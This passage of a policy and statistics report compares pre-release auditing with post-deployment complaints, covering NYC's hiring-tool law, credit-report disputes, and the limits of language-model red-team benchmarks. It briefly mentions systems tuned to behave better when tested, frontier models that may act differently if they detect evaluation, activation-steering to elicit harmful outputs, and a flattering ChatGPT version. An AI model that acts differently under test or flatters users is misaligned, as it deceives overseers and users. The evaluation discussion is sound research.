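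Stewart proposes to let people test the system themselves. Someone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application, and the company would have to run them on the version of the model that produced the decision. In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This result wouldn't get her the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

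Such a test would let one person find a kind of bias that otherwise shows up only when someone compares many applicants. A student whom a lender like Earnest had refused could have swapped her college for another and seen how her score changed. But she would have had to think of trying it, and she wouldn't have learned how many others the same input had hurt. An audit has the opposite limitation. As Stewart points out, an applicant can't tell whether her own refusal was wrong just from knowing that a model disadvantages a group by 3 percent.

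A company could also program its system to recognize these tests and behave better during them, as carmakers have done with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests and require logs showing whether the company handled test applications differently. Contesting decisions this way would therefore require auditors to check for such cheating.

Some people object to what a system is for, and changing their applications will not help them. As Ferrari Zumbini (2026) points out, officials increasingly use their discretion when they design an algorithm, before any individual case exists. A family that thinks a benefits office should give medical need more weight can appeal its own result, but the official who hears the appeal usually cannot change the weights.

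## The case for letting complaints direct audits

Auditors have to guess where to look, and people refused loans can't see the lender's records. Some researchers therefore want auditors to use complaints to decide what to examine, then check whether the complainants are right. If all the students refused by a lender like Earnest had reported their colleges to one organization, it might have noticed how many came from colleges with high default rates. An auditor could then have tested the effect of using those rates as an input to lending decisions.

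### Checking an earlier rule after a later harm

Under conditional scrutiny, a legal form of this idea, a regulator waits until harm appears before checking compliance with an earlier rule. For example, if a lender's approval rates differ between ethnic groups, the regulator can demand the list of inputs and the training data to see whether the lender used ethnicity or a close stand-in. If the lender used neither, it escapes punishment despite the difference.

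This works only if the lender keeps the evidence. If it retrains its model every month and deletes the old versions, the regulator may have nothing to inspect by the time anyone complains. Gillis and colleagues also give reasons to check compliance with some rules at the outset. For example, biometric data can leak before anyone has trained a model on it, and some researchers want developers to get a government license before building AI for air travel or power generation.

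In Gillis and colleagues' lending example, an audit followed every bad result. Complaints are a less reliable trigger. A lender with unfavorable data stood to gain 1 by choosing the risky model, which was worth 2 to it in bad times, over the conservative one, which was worth 1. If an audit always follows a bad result, any penalty above 1 removes that incentive. But if the regulator waits for complaints, and only one bad result in ten produces any, the penalty has to exceed 10.

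### Turning individual reports into an investigation

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose an institution that would collect complaints for this purpose. People affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves, and certain results would lead the administrator to act. Many similar bad experiences may point to a fault in the system even if each one means little on its own.

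The idea already works for vaccines. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Each report names the vaccine, describes what went wrong and includes some of the patient's demographic details. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. Officials therefore look for a condition that turns up after a given vaccine more often than expected from its usual frequency. If they find one, they investigate the possible link further and notify the people concerned.

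During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and published case studies. Researchers later analyzed the pooled VAERS reports and found that the extra risk fell on younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner. The first sign of myocarditis came from doctors, although VAERS has given the first sign of other side effects.

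In Dai and colleagues' hypothetical loan example, a nonprofit invites everyone who has applied to Bank X for a loan to report possible discrimination and give their demographic details. If the reports indicate that one group suffers disproportionately, for instance that the bank refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, it gathers evidence, perhaps for a discrimination suit. The nonprofit is in a weaker position than the vaccine agencies because it has no official power over the bank and doesn't see the applications that nobody reported. It can infer a gap in refusal rates from reports alone only under certain assumptions about who chooses to report.

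The administrator can be an organization that uses the system, the company that makes it, or an outside group. A hospital could collect its doctors' reports about an AI scribe, software that writes up appointments, and learn that it tends to make mistakes with medications taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the vendor. The company that makes a system knows most about it and can change it directly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but is often short of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues mention as a once-praised outside audit, no longer exists.

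Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The nearest evidence comes from projects that asked people for data on a question the organizers had already chosen. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. Another project, FairFare, pooled rideshare drivers' pay records, which helped the drivers organize and influenced legislation. Both projects are stronger evidence that pooled experiences can persuade people than that they can reveal unsuspected problems, though Mozilla's finding about language was new.

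Complaints on social media already lead to some fixes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT after users complained online. But a complaint spreads there only if it makes a good post, and a complaint about an undramatic fault that affects a small group may not. Dai and colleagues admit that a formal system would also have problems. People might submit false reports to damage a company, or might never hear that they can report.

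Dai and colleagues also argue that people should have a say over AI systems already in use, much as citizens keep the right to object to a government for as long as it governs. Projects that invite the public to help shape AI mostly do so earlier, while developers are still designing a model.

### Appeals, bug bounties and incident databases

Several existing channels also collect reports from outsiders, but they do different things with them.

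| Channel | Who reports | What the report is about | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The person who received a decision | Her own case | A reviewer upholds or changes the decision |
| Bug bounty | People who look for flaws, usually for a reward | One flaw in a system | The company fixes that flaw |
| Incident database | Members of the public, or software that scans the news | An event involving any AI system | The database records and classifies it |
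| Aggregated individual reporting | Anyone affected by one system | An experience with that system | The administrator looks for patterns and acts if they meet a stated condition |

Complaints filed to resolve individual cases can also show where to investigate. Equifax, for example, could have counted its disputes by furnisher and investigated the furnishers with unusually many. The CFPB sends each complaint about a financial company to that company, which must respond, and publishes the complaints in a database. Academics have found troubling patterns in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. They blame the CFPB's emphasis on answering each complaint, since the data could also be used for broader action.

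Auditors can't easily use incident databases to direct audits, because each entry tends to describe a news event. One entry records that police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned, but this doesn't help an auditor find out when the software misidentifies people.

An operator can also look for patterns without waiting for complaints. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations with the company's Claude models, which can reveal uses nobody had thought of. But because Clio doesn't rely on complaints, it doesn't pick out the conversations that users thought had gone wrong.

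### New York City's hiring law

A job applicant may have no idea that software scored her, whereas a patient knows that she received a vaccine and can find out which one. New York City nevertheless relies largely on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which regulates such scoring software.

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

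The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a bad ratio is not itself a violation. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

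In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 through June 2025. DCWP received "very few" complaints in that time, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) both put the number at two.

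DCWP had also looked for violations itself, but when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, it found only one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data behind the results and whether the company had posted the results properly. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. So a regulator that looks for violations itself can still miss most of them if it doesn't look carefully.

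Neither count measures how common violations are among New York employers. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. The sample therefore left out any employer that used a tool but published no audit. DCWP also declined to commit to investigating all 17 possible violations, so it isn't clear how many were real.

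### Why almost nobody complained

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints in two years would be consistent with that view, but also with widespread violations that applicants couldn't see or report.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by making 12 calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public hotline. Only three reached DCWP. Operators sent eight callers to the state labor department, according to RiskTemplate, and told one to take the matter up with the employer. These callers knew about the law and what they wanted to report, which few real applicants would.

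DCWP also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants would rarely know if the employer broke the law by giving no notice. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the violations that people can report: a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice. Someone who thinks a tool discriminated against her has to go to the city's Commission on Human Rights instead. Even if many people complained, DCWP would therefore learn more about missing documents than about biased tools.

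An early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), had already found how little outsiders could learn. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have given notice by email. Employers can also decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them, since it applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's conclusion. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can therefore confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to, which the researchers call "null compliance".

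The reports that employers did publish may give too favorable a picture. Of 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a discrimination suit.

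To see how the obstacles combine, suppose that employers reject 10,000 applicants using unaudited tools. Suppose also that one applicant in a hundred learns that a tool was involved, one in ten of those complains, and a quarter of the complaints reach DCWP, as in the test calls. DCWP then receives two or three complaints. If the city fully repaired the hotline, it would receive ten. If every applicant learned about the tool but the hotline stayed as it was, it would receive 250. Complaints can't direct audits if applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

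### Notice, and checks that don't wait for complaints

New York already requires notice, but an employer can satisfy the rule with a general statement on its website that mentions no specific job. The students in *Null Compliance* often failed to find a notice after clicking through an average of 17 pages. A message to each applicant that names the tool would be much harder to miss.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to give applicants written notice of a hiring tool's trade name and purpose, the personal data it analyzes and where the data came from, according to Cunningham and Witt. An applicant would then have the details that New York asks complainants to supply. But legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, so she may not know why she scored badly. Connecticut also doesn't require a bias audit. In Illinois, failing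 to tell employees about certain uses of AI has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, but by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on how to tell them.

A duty to give notice is hard to enforce through complaints, because applicants who don't receive the notice don't know they have been wronged. The Comptroller therefore recommended that DCWP look for violations on its own initiative and follow other leads, such as federal discrimination cases. Cunningham and Witt likewise tell employers that often only a structured review will detect non-compliance.

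Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for filing complaints, track complaints properly and review bias audits more carefully. But citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported, so it continues to depend on complaints.

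Random checks would address that dependence most directly. If DCWP picked employers at random, including those that had published nothing, and asked each whether and how it used a hiring tool, it could estimate how many were breaking the law. It could also learn how far to trust the absence of complaints from how often it found violations at employers that nobody had reported. A public register of audits would help less, because it would list only employers that had decided the law applied to them, but it would save a great deal of searching. The city has no such register, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, describe extensive difficulty finding the 116 public audits they located.

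*Null Compliance* stated that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff found that DCWP could do so and rarely did. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 DCWP had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. Limited resources are now a weaker reason for DCWP to wait for complaints than they were when it answered the Comptroller.

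## Which failures tests and complaints can each detect

Two complaints in two years revealed little about how many New York employers were breaking the law. A series of tests that find no failures can be just as hard to interpret. In both cases, an overseer needs to know how many failures could have gone unseen, and basic probability can help estimate that. The lending figures below are invented, as in the earlier examples.

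### What a clean test result rules out

If a system fails in a share p of its uses, each test passes with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The lender's model offers an absurd interest rate about once in 100,000 applications. A test of 10,000 applications has a 10 percent chance of including such an offer, and the lender would need about 300,000 to raise the chance to 95 percent. A test of 300 applications is enough to give the same 95 percent chance for a mistake that the model makes once in a hundred applications.

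Testers usually don't know the failure rate p and have to infer it from the results. If n tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below 5 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because none of their patients has had a particular complication.

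By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people then use the system 100 million times, the test result is compatible with anything from no failures to 30,000, so the bound is not a forecast. Drug regulators apply the same rule to some side effects discovered only after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

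Detecting very rare harms takes an impractical number of tests. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the distance as 275 million miles without a death.

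Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, the standard sets of prompts that developers use to test models. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time has only a 0.5 percent chance of giving none across all 520, so a test with no harmful answers is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 59 percent chance of the same result. Kaur wants developers who see no harmful answers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate, here about 1 in 174, instead of reporting only that they saw none.

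Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more tests. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. If a benchmark contains m variants of each prompt and the results within each set have a correlation of ρ, its n prompts provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

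Adding a second safeguard helps less than it seems to. Suppose the lender runs two models and makes an offer only if they agree, and each has passed 10,000 tests. If the models fail independently, multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates shows that both will fail on at most one application in 11 million. But the same unusual application might cause both to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that does not assume independence. It allows joint failures in 1.5 of every 10,000 applications, which is no better than the bound from testing the whole system 20,000 times without a failure.

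All these calculations hold only if the test inputs resemble real use. If the lender tests only salaried applicants and the absurd offers go to seasonal workers, even a million tests will miss the problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with about 9,000 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The calculations also require the system to behave the same in testing as in use, and a frontier model may not if it detects that it is being tested.

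### Searching for rare failures

Testers can do better than sampling at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

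Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in ten. If each harmful answer is a thousand times as likely to come from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 harmful answers in 500 samples then count as 0.05 failures in 500 samples, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers.

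*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the method's estimates become erratic or collapse if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. Another approach searches for inputs that trigger a given output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, this approach often finds no such inputs and puts the probability at zero.

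Testers can also extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to elicit a dangerous answer, then projected the highest probability they would find in a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their largest deployments were simulated and about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real ones involve billions of queries. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the tested ones.

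A skilled attacker's failure to break a model can be better evidence of safety than hundreds of ordinary prompts that reveal no problem. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But testers need to know those success rates, so they have to try the campaign on a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result of that trial.

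### How many failures become complaints

A tester who searches for a failure has to think of it first. People who use the system don't, and together they put it through far more trials than any tester could. The expected number of complaints is

N × p × v × a × c

where N is the number of decisions and p is again the failure rate. The other three terms are the chance that the affected person sees the failure (v), the chance that someone who sees it attributes it to the system or its operator (a), and the chance that someone who does both pursues a complaint (c). They correspond to the naming, blaming and claiming of Felstiner and colleagues.

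Suppose a lender makes a million decisions and gets 1 percent of them wrong, affecting 10,000 people. If 20 percent of those people see the error, half of those who see it blame the lender, and 10 percent of those who blame the lender complain, the lender receives 100 complaints. If nobody can see the error, nobody complains, however easy the lender makes it to complain.

With these chances, one failure in a hundred leads to a complaint. A million decisions therefore reveal as many failures as 10,000 tests in which the tester recognizes every failure, and 100 million decisions reveal as many as a million such tests. If the 30,000 failures that 10,000 clean tests could not rule out did happen, they would produce about 300 complaints. Contestation is thus well suited to rare failures that people can see, but the system would fail 100 times, on average, for each complaint.

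Many harms from medicines are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, but its monitoring program received reports of only 4 percent of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Much of this reporting depends on busy health professionals, so people with a grievance against an AI system might report more often.

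People who suspect discrimination have particular reasons to stay silent. *To Confront or Not to Confront* mentions that victims may not know what remedies exist, that lawyers turn down cases that are hard to win, and that the accused organization will probably fight back. Both v and c may therefore be low for the lender's bias.

A complaint count alone can't establish the failure rate, since 100 complaints could come from 100 failures that each led to a complaint or from 1,000 failures of which one in ten did. A survey can help distinguish these possibilities. Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, asked households about their problems and estimated how many grievances became claims and disputes. But even a survey misses harms that respondents never noticed.

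### When unfounded complaints hide a fault

Some complaints concern decisions that were correct. Suppose the lender normally receives 500 unfounded complaints a month and a new fault adds 100 justified ones. If people complain independently, the monthly total typically varies by chance by about 22, the square root of 500. An increase of 100 is more than four times that, so it would be easy to notice.

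If the lender normally receives 5,000 unfounded complaints a month, the total typically varies by about 71 through chance alone, and it would rise by 100 or more about one month in thirteen. At the 765,000 disputes a month that Equifax handled, the typical variation would be almost 900. Real totals vary more, because a news story can prompt many people to complain at once.

Sorting complaints by subject can make the fault visible again. If only 50 of the usual 5,000 concern interest rates, another 100 would triple that number. Drug-safety staff have a similar problem with coincidental illnesses. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be if the drug had no effect, then repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for underreporting.

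### Bias that no single applicant can see

Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, although the two are equally creditworthy. It refuses 50 of every 100 applicants in the second group, but would refuse only about 40 at the first group's rate. A refused applicant therefore has roughly a one in five chance of being among the ten refused because of the gap, and her own file doesn't show whether she is one of them.

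Asking around won't help her much. If she collects results from 40 people in each group, chance typically moves the observed gap by 11 points, more than the gap itself. With 400 in each group, it moves the gap by only √(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400), or 3.5 points. More generally, if r₁ and r₂ are the two approval rates, the number of cases needed from each group is about

7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

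The constant 7.84 in the formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap with a standard test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The formula gives 384 cases per group for approval rates of 60 and 50 percent, and about 9,500 for rates of 60 and 58 percent. Real groups also differ in income and debts, so an analyst would have to compare applicants with similar finances, which requires even more cases.

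### Finding harmed groups from reports alone

The lender has those cases, but an outside organization may have only the reports that people send it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find harmed groups from such reports by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. If women under 25 make up 10 percent of a bank's applicants but send 20 percent of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of two.

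The women may suffer more harm, or they may just report more readily, so Dai and colleagues need an assumption about reporting. For each group, they consider the number of reports, true or false, per actual harm. If no group's figure is more than b times the average, then members of a group overrepresented by a factor of at least β suffer harm at least β/b times as often as average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often.

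If every group reports only one harm in a hundred, each group's share of the reports stays the same and the organization just has to wait longer for enough of them. But the shares change when some groups report harm less readily than others, and the reports alone can't reveal those differences. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as readily will send an ordinary share of the reports, so the method will miss it. The method will also miss a failure that harms every group equally.

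Reports arrive one at a time, and anyone who ran an ordinary statistical test after each one would eventually get a false alarm. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use instead works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and, each time a report arrives, bets that it comes from a woman under 25. A win increases the bettor's money by 40 percent and a loss reduces it by 10 percent. If these women send 20 percent of the reports, the bettor breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The bettor can expect to profit only if they send more than that, meaning they are overrepresented by more than a factor of two.

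A bettor who can't expect to profit has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. An organization that starts with $1 for each of 29 groups, and flags a group only if its $1 grows to $290, therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of ever flagging a group wrongly, however often it checks the totals. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

Dai and colleagues first ran their tests on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the US vaccine database, in the order they arrived. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Doctors' case studies had already pointed to myocarditis, so this is good evidence that a few dozen reports can be enough to identify a harmed group once somebody knows which harm to look for.

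Dai and colleagues then used 2019 records from three large US mortgage lenders to look for groups that the lenders often refused despite healthy debt levels. Nobody had collected reports about these refusals, so the team simulated reports, using 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 runs. "Harm" is the rate of such refusals in the first group flagged, divided by the average rate.

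| Who tends to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy debt levels | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with heavy debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test tended to flag groups that really were worse off, even when most reports came from people the lenders had some reason to refuse. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test far slower, and in one run it flagged no group within 40,000 reports, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it later. The simulation is weaker evidence than the vaccine reports, because real applicants may not report in any of these three patterns.

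### Prospects for different kinds of failure

The table below shows how well each strategy should work in theory, assuming that testers use realistic inputs, the system behaves normally when tested, and complainants get a genuine review. The hardest failures to catch are rare, invisible and irreversible, because random tests will probably miss them and complaints come too late, if at all. The remaining option is a targeted search before release, which requires someone to think of the failure first.

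| Failure | Can the victim see it? | How frequent? | Reversible? | Ex ante auditing | Ex post contestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's loan in an applicant's file | Yes, if she sees the file | Depends on the records | Mostly | Poor, since the record arrives after release | Good |
| An absurdly high interest rate | Yes | Rare | Mostly | Poor with random tests, better with a targeted search | Good once many people use the system |
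| A score biased against one group | Rarely | Common | Partly | Good if testers compare groups | Poor for individuals, better if someone pools reports |
| A coding error that shifts everyone's score slightly | No | Common | Partly | Good if testers know the correct scores | Poor, even with pooled reports |
| A false facial recognition match that leads to an arrest | She sees the arrest, but perhaps not the software's role | Depends on the system and the group | No | Good if the error is common enough | Can protect others, but too late for her |
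| A chatbot answer that helps someone carry out a deadly attack | Not before the attack | Rare | No | Poor with random tests, better with a targeted search | Very poor |

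## How many credit-report errors consumers find and get corrected

In theory, contestation works best on errors such as a stranger's loan in a credit file. The United States has relied on consumers to find such errors since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, spent a decade studying how accurate the files are. Its final *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes three nationwide credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, with files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and others supply the information voluntarily.

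### From a wrong entry to a correction

Bureaus use names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers to decide whose file an entry belongs in. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so a bureau will accept an entry with the wrong number if the other details match well enough. One person's debt can therefore end up in the file of someone with a similar name.

The Act requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that does so can still send a lender an inaccurate file without breaking the law, and consumers have to find the errors those procedures miss.

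If a lender refuses an applicant because of her report, the adverse action notice names the bureau and tells her she can get a free copy and dispute it. She can also check her report every year, even without a refusal. If she finds an error, the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* generally advises contacting both the bureau and the furnisher. The bureau normally has 30 days to recheck the entry, which the Act calls a reinvestigation. It notifies the furnisher, which must investigate too. The bureau must then correct or delete any entry that is wrong or that nobody can verify.

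An applicant can sue if her dispute doesn't get the error corrected. A court can award her the amount she lost or, if the violation was willful, between $100 and $1,000 without proof of the amount. She can sue a furnisher for a careless investigation only if a bureau sent it the dispute, so someone who writes only to her bank can't sue the bank under this part of the Act.

A consumer can also complain to the CFPB, which expects the company to answer within 60 days. In 88 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2025, people said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

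### Errors in a random sample of reports

Disputes and complaints can't show how many credit reports contain errors, because they leave out people who never checked theirs. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) describes an early industry estimate with this problem. In 1992 the bureaus' trade association commissioned a study of people who had been refused credit. Only 8 percent requested their reports, and about 3 percent of those who did got the refusal reversed. Multiplying these figures gives 0.24 percent as the share of refusals caused by errors, but this assumes that everyone who didn't request a report had an accurate one. If errors were equally common among those people, the share would be about 3 percent.

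At the other extreme, the consumer group US PIRG asked people in 2004 to check their own reports, and 79 percent of the reports in its survey contained errors. People who found a mistake may have been more likely to return the survey.

The FTC's main study, published in 2012, avoided both problems by choosing people at random and helping them look for errors. A researcher reviewed all three bureaus' reports with each of 1,001 participants. Participants then disputed any possible errors that could affect their credit scores, using the usual process. The research team then obtained new reports and scores and compared them with the originals.

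| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

A risk tier is a band of scores that lenders treat alike, so a person in a better tier might get a cheaper car loan. Most errors had a smaller effect than that, and more than half of the scores that changed did so by fewer than 20 points. But 5 percent of 200 million people would be about 10 million.

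The study also shows why the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions changed on review, is a poor measure of accuracy. Of the 262 people who disputed something, 206 (79 percent) got a change. A bureau that looked only at its disputes could not work out from that rate that 21 percent of all participants had an entry that needed changing.

Turner and colleagues compared the FTC's results with their own industry-funded 2011 Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC) study, in which 2,338 people checked 3,876 reports. The figures below are shares of reports. They are lower than the FTC's shares of people because someone with an error in one report usually has two other reports without it.

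| Result | FTC | PERC |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer saw a possible error | 23.9% | 19.1% |
| The score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| The score rose by 25 points or more | 2% | Just under 1% |

Part of the difference arose because some of PERC's participants saw possible errors but didn't dispute them. If they had, with the same results as those who did, PERC's figure for large increases would have been 1.9 percent, almost the same as the FTC's. Since the bureaus had an interest in a low number, this agreement is useful evidence that serious errors affect a small share of reports.

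The two studies agree, but both could be biased in the same way because only about 4 percent of the people invited took part in each. The FTC's researchers matched participants to the population by demographic group and credit score, but people willing to spend an evening on their credit reports may still differ from others. They might be more careful with their finances or have volunteered because they suspected a mistake.

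The FTC also had to rely on the bureaus to confirm the errors. A bureau may delete an accurate entry because the furnisher never replied, which makes the error rate look too high, or keep a wrong entry because the furnisher insisted it was right, which makes the rate look too low. Because every participant had help, the study can't show how many of the 262 would have found their errors alone. Its figures are also more than a decade old. Turner and colleagues pointed out that researchers would have to repeat such studies to tell whether accuracy was improving.

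### When the bureau rejects the dispute

Many participants left the FTC's main study with at least one disputed entry unchanged. About a year after first contacting them, the research team tried to interview 179 of these people and reached 121. Of those, 37 now accepted that the entry was correct and 84 still thought something in their reports was wrong. Of the 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to continue and 4 hadn't decided.

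If the people the team couldn't reach felt the same way as those it reached, about 124 of the original 1,001 participants, or 12 percent, still believed their reports contained an error after disputing an entry. Some were surely mistaken, but the group is almost as large as the 13 percent whose scores changed, so the number of confirmed errors may leave out many real ones.

The 42 people who planned to give up were abandoning 93 possible disputes. For 40 percent of these, they said the error was unimportant or they weren't interested in pursuing it, and for another 23 percent they said they didn't have time. Poor communication may have contributed, because people who don't know why a dispute failed can't tell what evidence might change the result. Of the 121 people interviewed, 49 said the bureau had never told them it was leaving the entry unchanged. Another 56 remembered a notice, but 29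 of them said it gave no explanation.

Most corrections lasted. The team checked 202 of the 206 people whose reports had changed and found that a deleted entry had returned in only two cases. The CFPB later found that Equifax had inadequate safeguards against such returns. Both findings can be true, because a sample of 202 people is too small to rule out a return rate of 3 percent, which would affect a great many people nationwide.

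### Who disputes without help

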